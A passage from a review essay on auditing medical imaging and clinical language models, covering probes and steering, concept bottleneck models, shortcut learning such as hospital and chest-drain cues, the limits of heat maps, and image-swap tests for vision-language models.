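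The probe may still have relied on vocabulary. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at the earliest layer, where activations are usually close to the individual words. Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the words in a message, so this early probe may have been little more than a weighted word count. They did not compare it with a classifier trained on the words alone.

The low sensitivity is partly an artefact of the scoring program. Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which did not match the phrase "call your doctor". When the researchers refined the program, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 0.451 to 0.729, and missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. The hazards also include 21 privacy problems, which a good answer can address without any urgent phrase.

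Basu and colleagues argue that the original program treated steered and unsteered answers alike, so it did not bias the steering results. That is doubtful, because about half of the 79 "missed" hazards already had an acceptable answer. Steering could have "corrected" some of these just by changing the wording.

Their data do show that Qwen's activations separate these 400 cases better than its answers do. But the size of the difference is uncertain, and because the real messages include only 12 hazards, there is little evidence that the difference exists in ordinary triage.

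### Steering a radiology model in both directions

Mall and colleagues, who work for the developer of Harrison.Rad 1.5, ran their two-way steering test on 17 findings in chest X-rays and 24 in bone and joint X-rays. They steered at every word position, at strengths of −1, +1 and +2, and recorded how the score for the first piece of the finding's name changed.

A finding counted as bidirectional if subtracting the signal lowered its score and adding the signal raised it at both strengths. Eight of the 17 chest findings and 11 of the 24 bone and joint findings were bidirectional. The table shows examples from each group.

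| Finding | Probe's AUROC | Strength −1 | Strength +1 | Strength +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tissue swelling | 0.907 | −10.07 | +11.41 | +11.42 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.853 | −2.72 | +3.12 | +3.49 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.832 | −4.32 | +1.36 | +1.39 |
| Atelectasis | 0.785 | −4.44 | −7.44 | −7.63 |
| Loose body in a joint | 0.999 | −3.89 | −3.75 | −3.70 |
| Bone cyst | 0.985 | −4.40 | −7.39 | −7.44 |

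For 21 of the 41 findings, the score fell at every strength, whether Mall and colleagues added or subtracted the finding's direction. For atelectasis, adding the direction lowered the score more than subtracting it did. The researchers class these findings as "subtractive" and consider their directions reliable for detecting and suppressing the finding. But subtraction lowered the score for all 41 findings, and the researchers report no control with random directions, so a lower score after subtraction is weak evidence that the model uses the direction.

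The measurement is also hard to interpret. A language model chooses words by comparing their scores, so if every word's score falls by 5, the answer stays the same. The researchers report the score of only one word piece, so readers can't tell whether it changed relative to the alternatives. And a finding's name appears in both "there is an effusion" and "there is no effusion", so a higher score for the word doesn't necessarily mean a positive diagnosis.

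Comparing the scores at +1 and −1 removes some of this uncertainty, because a disturbance that lowers the score in both directions cancels out. The score was higher at +1 than at −1 for 36 of the 41 findings. The exceptions were atelectasis, pleural effusion, central venous catheters, bone cysts and lytic lesions (areas where bone has dissolved). If the directions were unrelated to the findings, we would expect a higher score at +1 for only about half of them, so the model's output seems to depend on many of these directions. These include some in the "subtractive" group, such as pneumothorax, where subtracting lowered the score by 3.65 and adding lowered it by only 0.60.

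Probe performance did not reliably predict which findings would respond to steering. The bidirectional findings had a higher average AUROC than the rest on chest films (0.93 against 0.82) but a lower one on bone and joint films (0.87 against 0.92).

Even a bidirectional result does not show that the model uses the named finding, because many directions overlap. In the chest model, the directions for endotracheal tubes (breathing tubes) and central venous catheters have a cosine similarity of 0.75, so a push along one moves the activation three quarters as far along the other. Reporting every other finding's score after each push would show how specific the effect is.

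### Models with a layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is meant to make this kind of investigation unnecessary. It first converts the input into scores for named concepts, such as "fluid at the lung base", and then calculates its answer from those scores. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes the appeal for clinicians, who can inspect the scores in familiar terms. It also criticises many such models for treating concepts as independent, although diseases and their signs depend on one another.

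Steerling shows that a model with a concept layer does not necessarily use it. In Steerling, 99.92% of concept values were below 0.01. The concepts that Basu and colleagues steered averaged 0.053 for detected hazards and 0.051 for missed ones, so the layer hardly distinguished the two. The researchers conclude that most of the model's information bypasses the concepts. Setting such small values to zero also changes them very little, which is another reason to suspect that random sampling caused many of the changed answers.

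The final step is easier to check in CLEAR, a chest X-ray model from Han, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*). CLEAR compares each film with 368,294 short observations, such as "mild cardiomegaly", that a language model extracted from radiology reports. A linear classifier then combines the similarity scores, so every observation has an explicit weight in the answer. Han and colleagues trained the underlying network on 873,342 pairs of films and reports.

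The researchers used these weights to investigate poor results for enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the heart and the tissues between the lungs. The most heavily weighted observations mainly described atelectasis, which often accompanied the enlargement in the training data. When they kept only the 49,167 observations about the mediastinum and refitted the linear classifier, its AUROC on 500 test films rose from 0.727 to 0.784. The reported uncertainty of about 0.001 covers only the 20 refits and does not measure how much the result depends on which patients were in the test set.

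After the change, the weights pointed only to mediastinal observations. This was inevitable because Han and colleagues had deleted all the others, though they present the result as confirmation. The remaining scores may still carry information about atelectasis, because they all come from the same summary of the film, and 49,167 different combinations of the numbers in that summary can preserve most of what it contains.

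The researchers also overstate their case when they claim that such a correction is "fundamentally impossible" in a model without named concepts. An auditor who suspected atelectasis could erase it from any frozen model's embeddings and refit the head, though CLEAR's weights make it much easier to suspect. The correction was also only partial compared with CheXzero, an earlier model, which had an AUROC of 0.896 for the same finding before anyone trained a classifier on these labels and 0.728 afterwards.

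CLEAR's design guarantees that the classifier uses the scores, but not that a score measures what its name describes. A peer reviewer objected that the scores reflect statistical similarity and that nobody had verified them against the findings in the image. Han and colleagues agreed and added this limitation to the paper.

They also asked three radiologists to rate 130 observation-diagnosis pairs. On average, the radiologists considered 89.8% of the observations relevant to the diagnosis and none an artefact of the dataset. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, they rated 80% as valid but non-specific, which supports the researchers' own explanation of the problem. But the radiologists judged only the wording of each observation, so "widened mediastinum" would have passed even if its score actually responded to a scanner mark.

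A concept's name can even describe a shortcut. The supplement to *CLEAR* lists concepts chosen for a smaller bottleneck model, including a pneumothorax "reduced with chest tube in place". A model that relies on this concept could recognise treated patients by the tube and miss the untreated ones. Other listed concepts describe opacities that "have worsened", which a single film cannot show.

Some newer designs tie the names even less closely to what the model encodes. The model in *MedCORE* (Khan, Khan and Mahapatra, 2026) diagnoses skin lesions through five criteria, including asymmetry and border irregularity. It represents each criterion as a long list of numbers instead of a single score, and mixes the five lists before it classifies the lesion. Training pulls each list towards a text description of its criterion, but mainly rewards the correct diagnosis. The list for "border irregularity"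 can therefore encode the presence of a ruler or a skin marking if that helps predict the diagnosis, and a clinician who sees the criterion's name and weight would not know.

### Evidence strength that models encode but do not report

A doctor who reads an AI summary needs to know whether a claim rests on several large trials or one small one. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested whether language models encode the strength of the evidence behind a claim and whether they report it. He assembled 20,611 clinical claims, each assigned one of four grades of evidence from high to very low, and tested 22 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

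Linear probes recovered the grade from every model, with a median AUROC of 0.718. When Tayebi Arasteh asked the models to state the grade, 16 gave usable answers, and their median accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 47.1% for the probes. He compares both figures with the 25% expected from random guessing. But 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had the grade "low", so always answering "low" would give 48.5% accuracy, which is higher than the probes' median. He also excluded models that gave the same grade in more than 80% of their answers, which would have removed a model that always answered "low".

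The order of the grades is better evidence. The probes' scores had a median rank correlation of 0.342 with the true grades, while the models' stated grades had a correlation of −0.034. The probes therefore recovered some information about the grade that the models did not report.

Most of that information was in the wording of the claims. A simple classifier that counted words and letter sequences had an AUROC of 0.789, higher than the probe on any of the 22 models, and adding the activations made it worse. Probes trained on two grading systems and tested on the third performed barely better than chance, at 0.520. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the best probe score, which would be surprising if the probes were measuring medical understanding.

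The labels may also partly explain the low accuracy of the stated grades. About 96% of the graded claims come from a database of single trials, and each claim's grade depends on how its trial's risk of bias ranks within that database. One sentence about a trial's result does not normally reveal this ranking, so even an expert might fail to state the grade.

Tayebi Arasteh found no evidence from steering that the models use the signal. He pushed the activations of six models along the grade direction and measured their expressed certainty. The effect was not reliably different from that of random directions, and it exceeded the random effect in only three of the six models. This agrees with the rest of his results, since there is little reason to expect a model to express more certainty because a claim contains words that are common in one database.

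### Using a probe as a separate alarm

Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model's answer alone and using a probe to flag cases for human review. It then no longer matters whether the model uses the information, because the probe is another diagnostic test. The hospital can measure how many errors it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

This makes the choice of test data critical. A probe that detected only whether a physician had written the case would score 0.826 on the full set of 400. In a clinic, where every message is real, it would give all patients the same score and so could not identify hazards. The study's 12 real hazards are too few to rule out serious weaknesses. Even if the probe had caught all 12, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 76%.

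False alarms would also be common, because hazards are rare. At the 6% rate in the study's real messages, 1,000 messages would contain 60 hazards. An alarm with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would catch 54 of them and flag 94 benign messages, so just over a third of its alerts would be correct. That may be acceptable if a nurse can check each alert quickly, but the hospital has to account for that work.

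The alarm must also do better than simpler alternatives. Tayebi Arasteh's probes for weakly supported claims had a median AUROC of 0.692, and he reports that a plain text classifier performs about as well. Their median accuracy was 70.6%, but 72.9% of the test claims were weakly supported, so flagging every claim would have been slightly more accurate. A text classifier also doesn't need the model's activations, which a commercial vendor may not provide, and it keeps working when the vendor updates the model. A probe usually has to be refitted after an update because the activations change.

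A probe is most attractive when the model extracts useful information that would be hard to extract again, as an image encoder may do. But if the encoder loses a small nodule before the layer the probe reads, both the model's answer and the probe's alarm will miss it. A second system that works from the original film can catch that nodule, so a hospital choosing an alarm should compare the two on the same patients, counting only the main model's errors.

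## Shortcuts in medical images and what heat maps reveal of them

Researchers found the best-known shortcuts in medical imaging by testing models at new hospitals, scoring subgroups of patients separately, altering the images, or training a model to predict something that an X-ray could not plausibly show. They did not use probes, erasure or steering. Heat maps, which score each part of an image by its contribution to the output, sometimes helped them find the shortcut cue.

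### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 1.2% of films had a pneumonia label, compared with 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new films from the same two institutions and 0.815 on films from a third, in Indiana.

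A program that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the joint test set. In almost three quarters of the pairs that AUROC compares, the film with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the film without it came from the NIH. The network's AUROC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. These figures imply that the network ranked nearly all of the cross-hospital pairs correctly.

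The network ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it ranked patients within Mount Sinai. Its score dropped in Indiana only because mixing patients from two very different hospitals had inflated the original score of 0.931.

To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied.

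| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did on patients from the hospitals they were trained on, which is good evidence that they learned to use the hospital as a shortcut. It is less certain that this made them worse on patients from other hospitals, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for its best and worst results overlap.

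A model trained and tested at a single hospital can still rely on shortcuts. Another network correctly identified all 6,254 of Mount Sinai's films as inpatient or emergency department films, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's films were stored with black and white reversed.

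### COVID-19 models that failed at new sites

Early in the pandemic, developers often took all their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and all their other X-rays from another. A model could then get every answer right by recognising which collection an X-ray came from. Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek, working with Su-In Lee at the University of Washington, rebuilt models of this kind and tested them on X-rays from other hospital systems. The models' accuracy fell by half, according to the Allen School (2021), the university's computer science department. Models trained on a different dataset, which came from a single region and seemed less vulnerable to this problem, also did worse on outside X-rays.

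A drop in a model's performance at a new site is a warning, but it does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 between two groups of patients at the same institution. Changes in the patients or the disease could cause such a drop, even in a model that uses only the lungs.

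DeGrave and Janizek therefore looked for the cue itself. Some of their heat maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the film. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they then swapped the written markers between positive and negative films and found that the models' performance depended on them. The heat maps had suggested a cause for the failure at new sites, but the swap was needed to show that the models used the markers.

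### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut by examining a model's mistakes. The model was a copy of a well-known network, trained on the NIH's 112,120 chest films. A radiologist reviewed the pneumothorax cases it had missed and noticed that many had no chest drain. He then labelled the test films for drains so that the researchers could score the films with and without drains separately.

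The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the test cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal.

The three AUROC figures cannot all come from the same comparison. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same negative films, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.906, rather than the reported value.

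A gap between subgroups can also have causes other than a shortcut. An untreated pneumothorax may be smaller and harder to see, in which case even a model that ignored drains would miss it more often. In the same paper, a hip fracture model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, a difference that can be explained without a shortcut. The evidence that models use drains as a shortcut is stronger when combined with Kina and Petersen's experiment, in which the researchers controlled how often drains and disease occurred together.

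Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the subgroups automatically, by clustering the model's activations on films with the disease. Drains appeared in 17% of the films in the cluster with the most errors and in 84% of those in the cluster with the fewest. The method was much less useful on bone films, where metal implants were about equally common in both clusters.

### Knees, beer and refried beans

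Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They chose these labels to make a medical explanation implausible. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that there were over 25,000 X-rays. Murphy's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUROC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

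The clinic is a likely cue. In related work, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinical centre from a knee film with over 95% accuracy. Patients differed considerably between centres, and their eating habits may well differ too. According to InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, removing such cues helped only slightly, because the networks learned others in their place. Some of those may be real features of the patient. Age, sex and body weight all affect a knee film and are related to drinking, so the result for beer may not come entirely from clinics and equipment.

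Training a model to predict an absurd label from knee films tests the research method as a whole. The result shows that an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out films is not enough to establish that a knee contains information about a disease. Researchers would still have to test any particular arthritis model to learn whether it uses information about which clinic took the film.

### Whether foundation models inherit these cues

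*SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 framework for detecting shortcuts in embeddings, warns that a shortcut encoded by a foundation model can spread to every application that uses its embeddings. Probes provide plenty of evidence that such embeddings encode shortcuts, since they can read the scanner manufacturer from them. Mall and colleagues found that probes detected signs of treatment in Harrison.Rad 1.5 more accurately than some diseases, with AUROCs of 0.965 for breathing tubes and 0.956 for pacemakers but only 0.797 for pneumothorax.

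There is less evidence that finished applications use these cues. Whether a new head uses a drain as a cue depends on its training data, so auditors have to repeat the subgroup test on each product's task data.

Someone must also know which subgroups to compare. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups in which a model fails often do not match any category in the available records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that clustering the embeddings may not help, because training tends to make networks discard differences in image acquisition. But probes identify the scanner easily, which suggests that networks often discard less of this information than the paper implies.

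### How a heat map is calculated

Heat maps seem to offer a way round this difficulty, since nobody has to name the cue in advance. Three methods are especially common.

Grad-CAM uses the output of the last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids that each respond to a different pattern. For each grid, it calculates how much the score would change, on average, if one of the grid's values increased slightly, and uses that average as the grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the film. With a 7 × 7 grid and a film of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the map cannot outline a small nodule.

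Integrated gradients compares the film with a baseline, often a black image. It moves from the baseline to the film in small steps and averages the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input. If x is the input, b is the baseline and f is the model's score, then

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b). SHAP starts with typical values for all inputs, replaces them with the actual values one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. An input's attribution is the average change in the score when that input is replaced, taken over all possible orders. Software usually estimates this average from a sample of orders because the total number is enormous.

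For a linear model, the gradient is just the weight wᵢ, so integrated gradients gives wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). SHAP gives the same formula if the inputs are independent and b is the average film. Suppose a model scores films as

score = fluid + 3 × mark

where fluid is the amount of visible fluid, and mark is 1 if the scanner mark is present and 0 if not. The model reports an effusion when the score is at least 2.5. The average film has a fluid value of 1 and a mark value of 0.5.

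| Film | Score | Attributions from a blank baseline | Attributions from an average film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid 2, no mark | 2 (missed) | fluid +2, mark 0 | fluid +1, mark −1.5 |
| Fluid 0, mark present | 3 (false alarm) | fluid 0, mark +3 | fluid −1, mark +1.5 |

These attributions are all correct, but they measure slightly different things. On the first film, the model misses an effusion because the mark is absent, but a map with a blank baseline highlights only the fluid and looks reassuring. The same problem arises for a patient with an untreated pneumothorax and no drain. Grad-CAM can also fail to show the effect of a missing mark because it discards negative contributions. Heat maps are therefore much better at explaining a false alarm caused by a visible mark than a missed case caused by its absence.

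### Why heat maps miss a cue that is everywhere

Suppose a hospital's image processing slightly changes all 49 cells of a 7 × 7 grid, and each change adds 0.1 to a model's score. A mark in one corner adds another 1.0. The processing contributes 4.9 of the total of 5.9, or 83%. But the corner cell has a value of 1.1 and every other cell has 0.1, so on a colour scale that runs up to the maximum, the corner stands out and the rest of the heat map looks almost blank. Subtracting the average from every cell removes the processing's contribution from the map completely.

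Zech and colleagues met this problem with their network for identifying hospitals. On 100 NIH films, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no film had fewer than 21 such cells. The researchers subtracted the average to make the pictures readable, and the pictures then highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not solve the problem, because many other cells were also enough to identify the NIH, but a reader who saw only these pictures might conclude that it would.

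Showing the unadjusted values, or adding them up over regions, would help with a diffuse cue like this. But even a uniform map would not show whether the cue was contrast, compression, blur or the patient's build, because a heat map shows only where a cue is. The signs of a patient's race are also spread over a chest film.

### Testing whether the maps depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A heat map that reflects what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which sends only positive signals back through the network, produced nearly the same map after the researchers randomised the upper layers. Its maps mostly traced edges in the image, which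 can look convincing on a radiograph whatever the model has learned. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it describes their effect correctly.

A second kind of test compares the maps with radiologists' markings. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods on ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven located the findings less accurately than a radiologist, and the gap for Grad-CAM was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods on pneumothorax and pneumonia for location accuracy, sensitivity to randomised weights, and agreement between repeated training runs and between network designs. Every method failed at least one test.

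When a heat map matches the radiologist's marking poorly, the map may misrepresent a sound model, or it may correctly show that the model uses something else. Developers sometimes overlook both possibilities. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* presents Grad-CAM maps as "compelling evidence" that a cancer classifier learned real disease patterns. The maps' average overlap with the experts' outlines, measured as the shared area divided by the total area covered by the two together, was only 0.08. At that overlap, a highlighted region and a lesion of equal size would share about 15% of their area.

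A heat map that matches the relevant anatomy is ambiguous too, particularly when that anatomy fills the middle of every image. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* reports that Grad-CAM highlighted the knee joint for a model that predicts joint replacement. That is the hoped-for result, but a model could also pick up differences in exposure or positioning between clinics from the joint. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the heat maps for the refried-bean model as spurious.

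### The right region and the wrong answer

Mall and colleagues directly compared how Harrison.Rad 1.5 located findings with how it diagnosed them. They tested the model on two public collections in which experts had drawn boxes around the findings, and counted a hit when the region the model's heat map highlighted fell within the box.

| Films | Heat map on the right region | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
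| Chest | 90.2% | 61.2% |
| Bone and joint | 78.7% | 90.2% |

On the chest films, the map was right but the answer was wrong in at least 29% of cases (90.2 − 61.2), regardless of how the two kinds of error overlapped. On the bone films, the answer was right but the map was wrong in at least 11.5% of cases. An auditor could not have told from the location the map highlighted whether the model had interpreted the finding correctly.

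The hit rate on chest images does not establish that the model's answers are grounded in the image, although the researchers take it as evidence that they are and compare the model's mistakes to those of a radiologist who looks at an abnormality but misjudges it. They do not report the hit rate expected by chance, and a map that always highlighted the same central part of the chest might often land in a large box around the heart or lung. Fractures usually have smaller boxes, which could explain the lower hit rate on bone films.

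The wording of the question may also have guided the map. Mall and colleagues note that questions about a pneumothorax and about rib fractures produce different maps of the same film. A model could associate the word "effusion" with the base of the lung without detecting any fluid there. Asking the same question about films without the finding would show how much of the hit rate comes from the question.

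Even an accurate heat map only identifies a region, and a region contains many kinds of information. The part of a chest X-ray that shows a collapsed lung may also show the drain used to treat it. If the map highlights that part, readers cannot tell from the map which of the two raised the model's score.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also plant a shortcut and check whether the maps reveal it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of every child in one of five bone-age classes and trained a network on the altered dataset. To confirm that the network used the tag, they added it to X-rays from other classes and required more than 85% of these to move into the tagged class. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%.

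They then compared heat maps of tagged films with an ideal map that marked only the tag. Identical images score 1 for similarity, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method | Network that uses the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

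All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it, only somewhat less strongly, when the network did not. Guided backpropagation scored highest in both cases, which might be expected because it traces sharp edges. A highlighted tag gives an auditor good reason to test whether the model depends on it, but not to conclude that it does. When the planted cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods reliably revealed it.

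The researchers also simulated an auditor who does not know about the tag and sees only films without one. They compared the two networks' maps of these films and concluded that the maps would not alert the auditor to the problem. The evidence for this is less clear, because the similarity for three of the four methods was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. However, two normal networks might differ just as much, and an auditor rarely has a normal version of the network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), written partly in response, found that explanations often contain substantial information about a network's reliance on a planted cue, but in a form that people often cannot see.

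Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that used a planted cue, the median was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible cues. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. The median was as low as 2 only in the group that had received the warning and saw scores from TCAV, which measures how sensitive the output is to a concept the user names.

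Other results are more favourable. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted three kinds of cue in chest X-rays and compared five explanation methods with Attri-Net, a classifier they had designed to produce its own explanations. SHAP and Attri-Net performed best, and they considered both reliable enough to identify faulty models. The result for Attri-Net needs independent confirmation because its designers ran the test.

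Attri-Net produces one picture for a whole class as well as a map for each film. In *Attri-Net* (2024), the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to films with an enlarged heart, and the text was clearly legible in the class picture for that condition. It also appeared faintly in the class picture for fluid in the lungs, although nobody had planted it for that condition. The two conditions often occur together, so the shortcut had apparently spread from one to the other. An auditor looking at individual heat maps for enlarged hearts would not have seen this.

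### A mathematical limit

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that using certain attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, to infer how a model's output responds to small changes in an input may work no better than guessing. The result holds for sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks. It covers methods with two properties: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and the attributions for the sum of two models are the sum of their separate attributions.

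Two models with one input, the density of a shadow, show why. Let the baseline density be 0 and the patient's be 1. Model A's score equals the density. Model B's score rises to 2 at a density of 0.5, then falls steadily, reaching 1 at a density of 1. Both scores go from 0 at the baseline to 1 for the patient, so the shadow must get an attribution of 1 in both models. But if the density increases to 1.1, A's score rises to 1.1 and B's falls to 0.8. The attribution is the same even though a denser shadow counts as a sign of disease in A and a sign of health in B.

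Some attributions are still useful despite the theorem. The formula for linear models describes their behaviour exactly, and in the one-input example the attribution correctly gives the effect of completely removing the shadow. Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem because its values need not add up to any particular total, but for the same reason it has no guarantee. To find out how a model responds to a change, the auditor can make the change and run the model again.

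### What heat maps do well

The best argument for heat maps is that they have revealed real shortcuts with little effort. Paul Yi and collaborators used 40,561 X-rays of the arm and hand to train a network to separate normal from abnormal images. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reports that a radiologist inspected 500 of the network's heat maps and found that 89% emphasised the printed labels, such as those marking left and right. Nobody had to record the labels beforehand, and one specialist could do the inspection.

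When the researchers covered the labels and trained a new network, 91% of its maps emphasised the anatomy, and the AUROC rose from 0.844 to 0.857. A network trained on the labels alone reached 0.638, so the labels carried some information about the diagnosis. The labels dominated 89% of the original network's maps, even though a network could do slightly better without them. The maps correctly identified a suspicious cue but were a poor guide to how much performance depended on it.

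Heat maps work best when the cue is visible, occupies a small area and lies away from the disease. Adebayo and colleagues advise auditors to use films that contain the suspected cue and to calculate the map for the diagnosis that the cue favours. A single film cannot establish that a model relies on a watermark, because that claim is about watermarked films in general, as *ExSum* (2022) points out. Janizek drew the same lesson from the COVID-19 models, which could appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays. After finding a suspected cue, the auditor can cover it or swap it between films and measure the effect.

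Some newer models compute the heat map as part of the prediction. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies separate patches of a chest X-ray and combines the results, so each patch's contribution is known exactly. Its average AUROC over 14 labels was 0.902, slightly below the 0.911 of a conventional network of similar design. But knowing how much a patch contributed does not show what the model used inside it, and a difference in image processing could affect every patch.

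### Whether explanations protect clinicians

In practice, heat maps often have to be useful to busy clinicians who see one patient at a time. Some evidence suggests that they can help when the model is accurate. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without heat maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. They had already seen every image before the second reading, which could explain some or all of the gain. The maps matched the radiologists' outlines well, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a model is wrong.

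Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) at the University of Michigan tested that case in a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased ones, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone or with heat maps.

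| What the clinician saw | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The maps highlighted regions that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, but this did not make most clinicians less likely to follow the prediction. The study used an online survey, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients, or less careful when they are short of time. Most participants had not known that AI models could be systematically biased in this way. Telling them which cue to look for might have helped, although in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment even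 that warning was not enough to make people reject a faulty model based on its heat maps.

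## Swapping, hiding and removing the image

A vision-language model can take a shortcut from the wording of the question, which a heat map of the image would not show. "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?" names a disease, and if the answer in a test set is usually "yes", a model can score well without the X-ray. Exam questions contain more clues, because they often describe the patient's history and symptoms. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* reports that on 233 questions with images from the Japanese radiology board examination, OpenAI's o3 answered 72% correctly with the images and 67% from the text alone.

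To separate the two sources, an auditor can keep the question fixed and change only the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions:

- 1,400 ask about a finding that is present in 650 of the films and absent in 750.
- 452 ask about a finding that radiologists had marked with a box, so the right answer is always "yes".
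- 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the film. Most of these sentences contain a planted error.

The eight systems tested were five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and one set of linear classifiers on frozen RAD-DINO embeddings, which received only the film.

### Two swaps

Both swaps replace the film with another patient's. In the same-label swap, the new film has the same label for the finding in question, and in the opposite-label swap it has the other one. The researchers looked only at questions about findings that a system had answered correctly with the original film, and calculated three numbers:

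- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of these answers that stay the same after the same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change after the opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR), with all rates in percent.

The subtracted term is how often answers change when the label does not. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model from Google, kept 76.1% of its correct answers after the same-label swap and changed 53.5% after the opposite-label swap, so its premium is

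53.5 − (100 − 76.1) = 29.6

More than half of its answers changed when the label changed, but almost a quarter changed merely because the film came from someone else.

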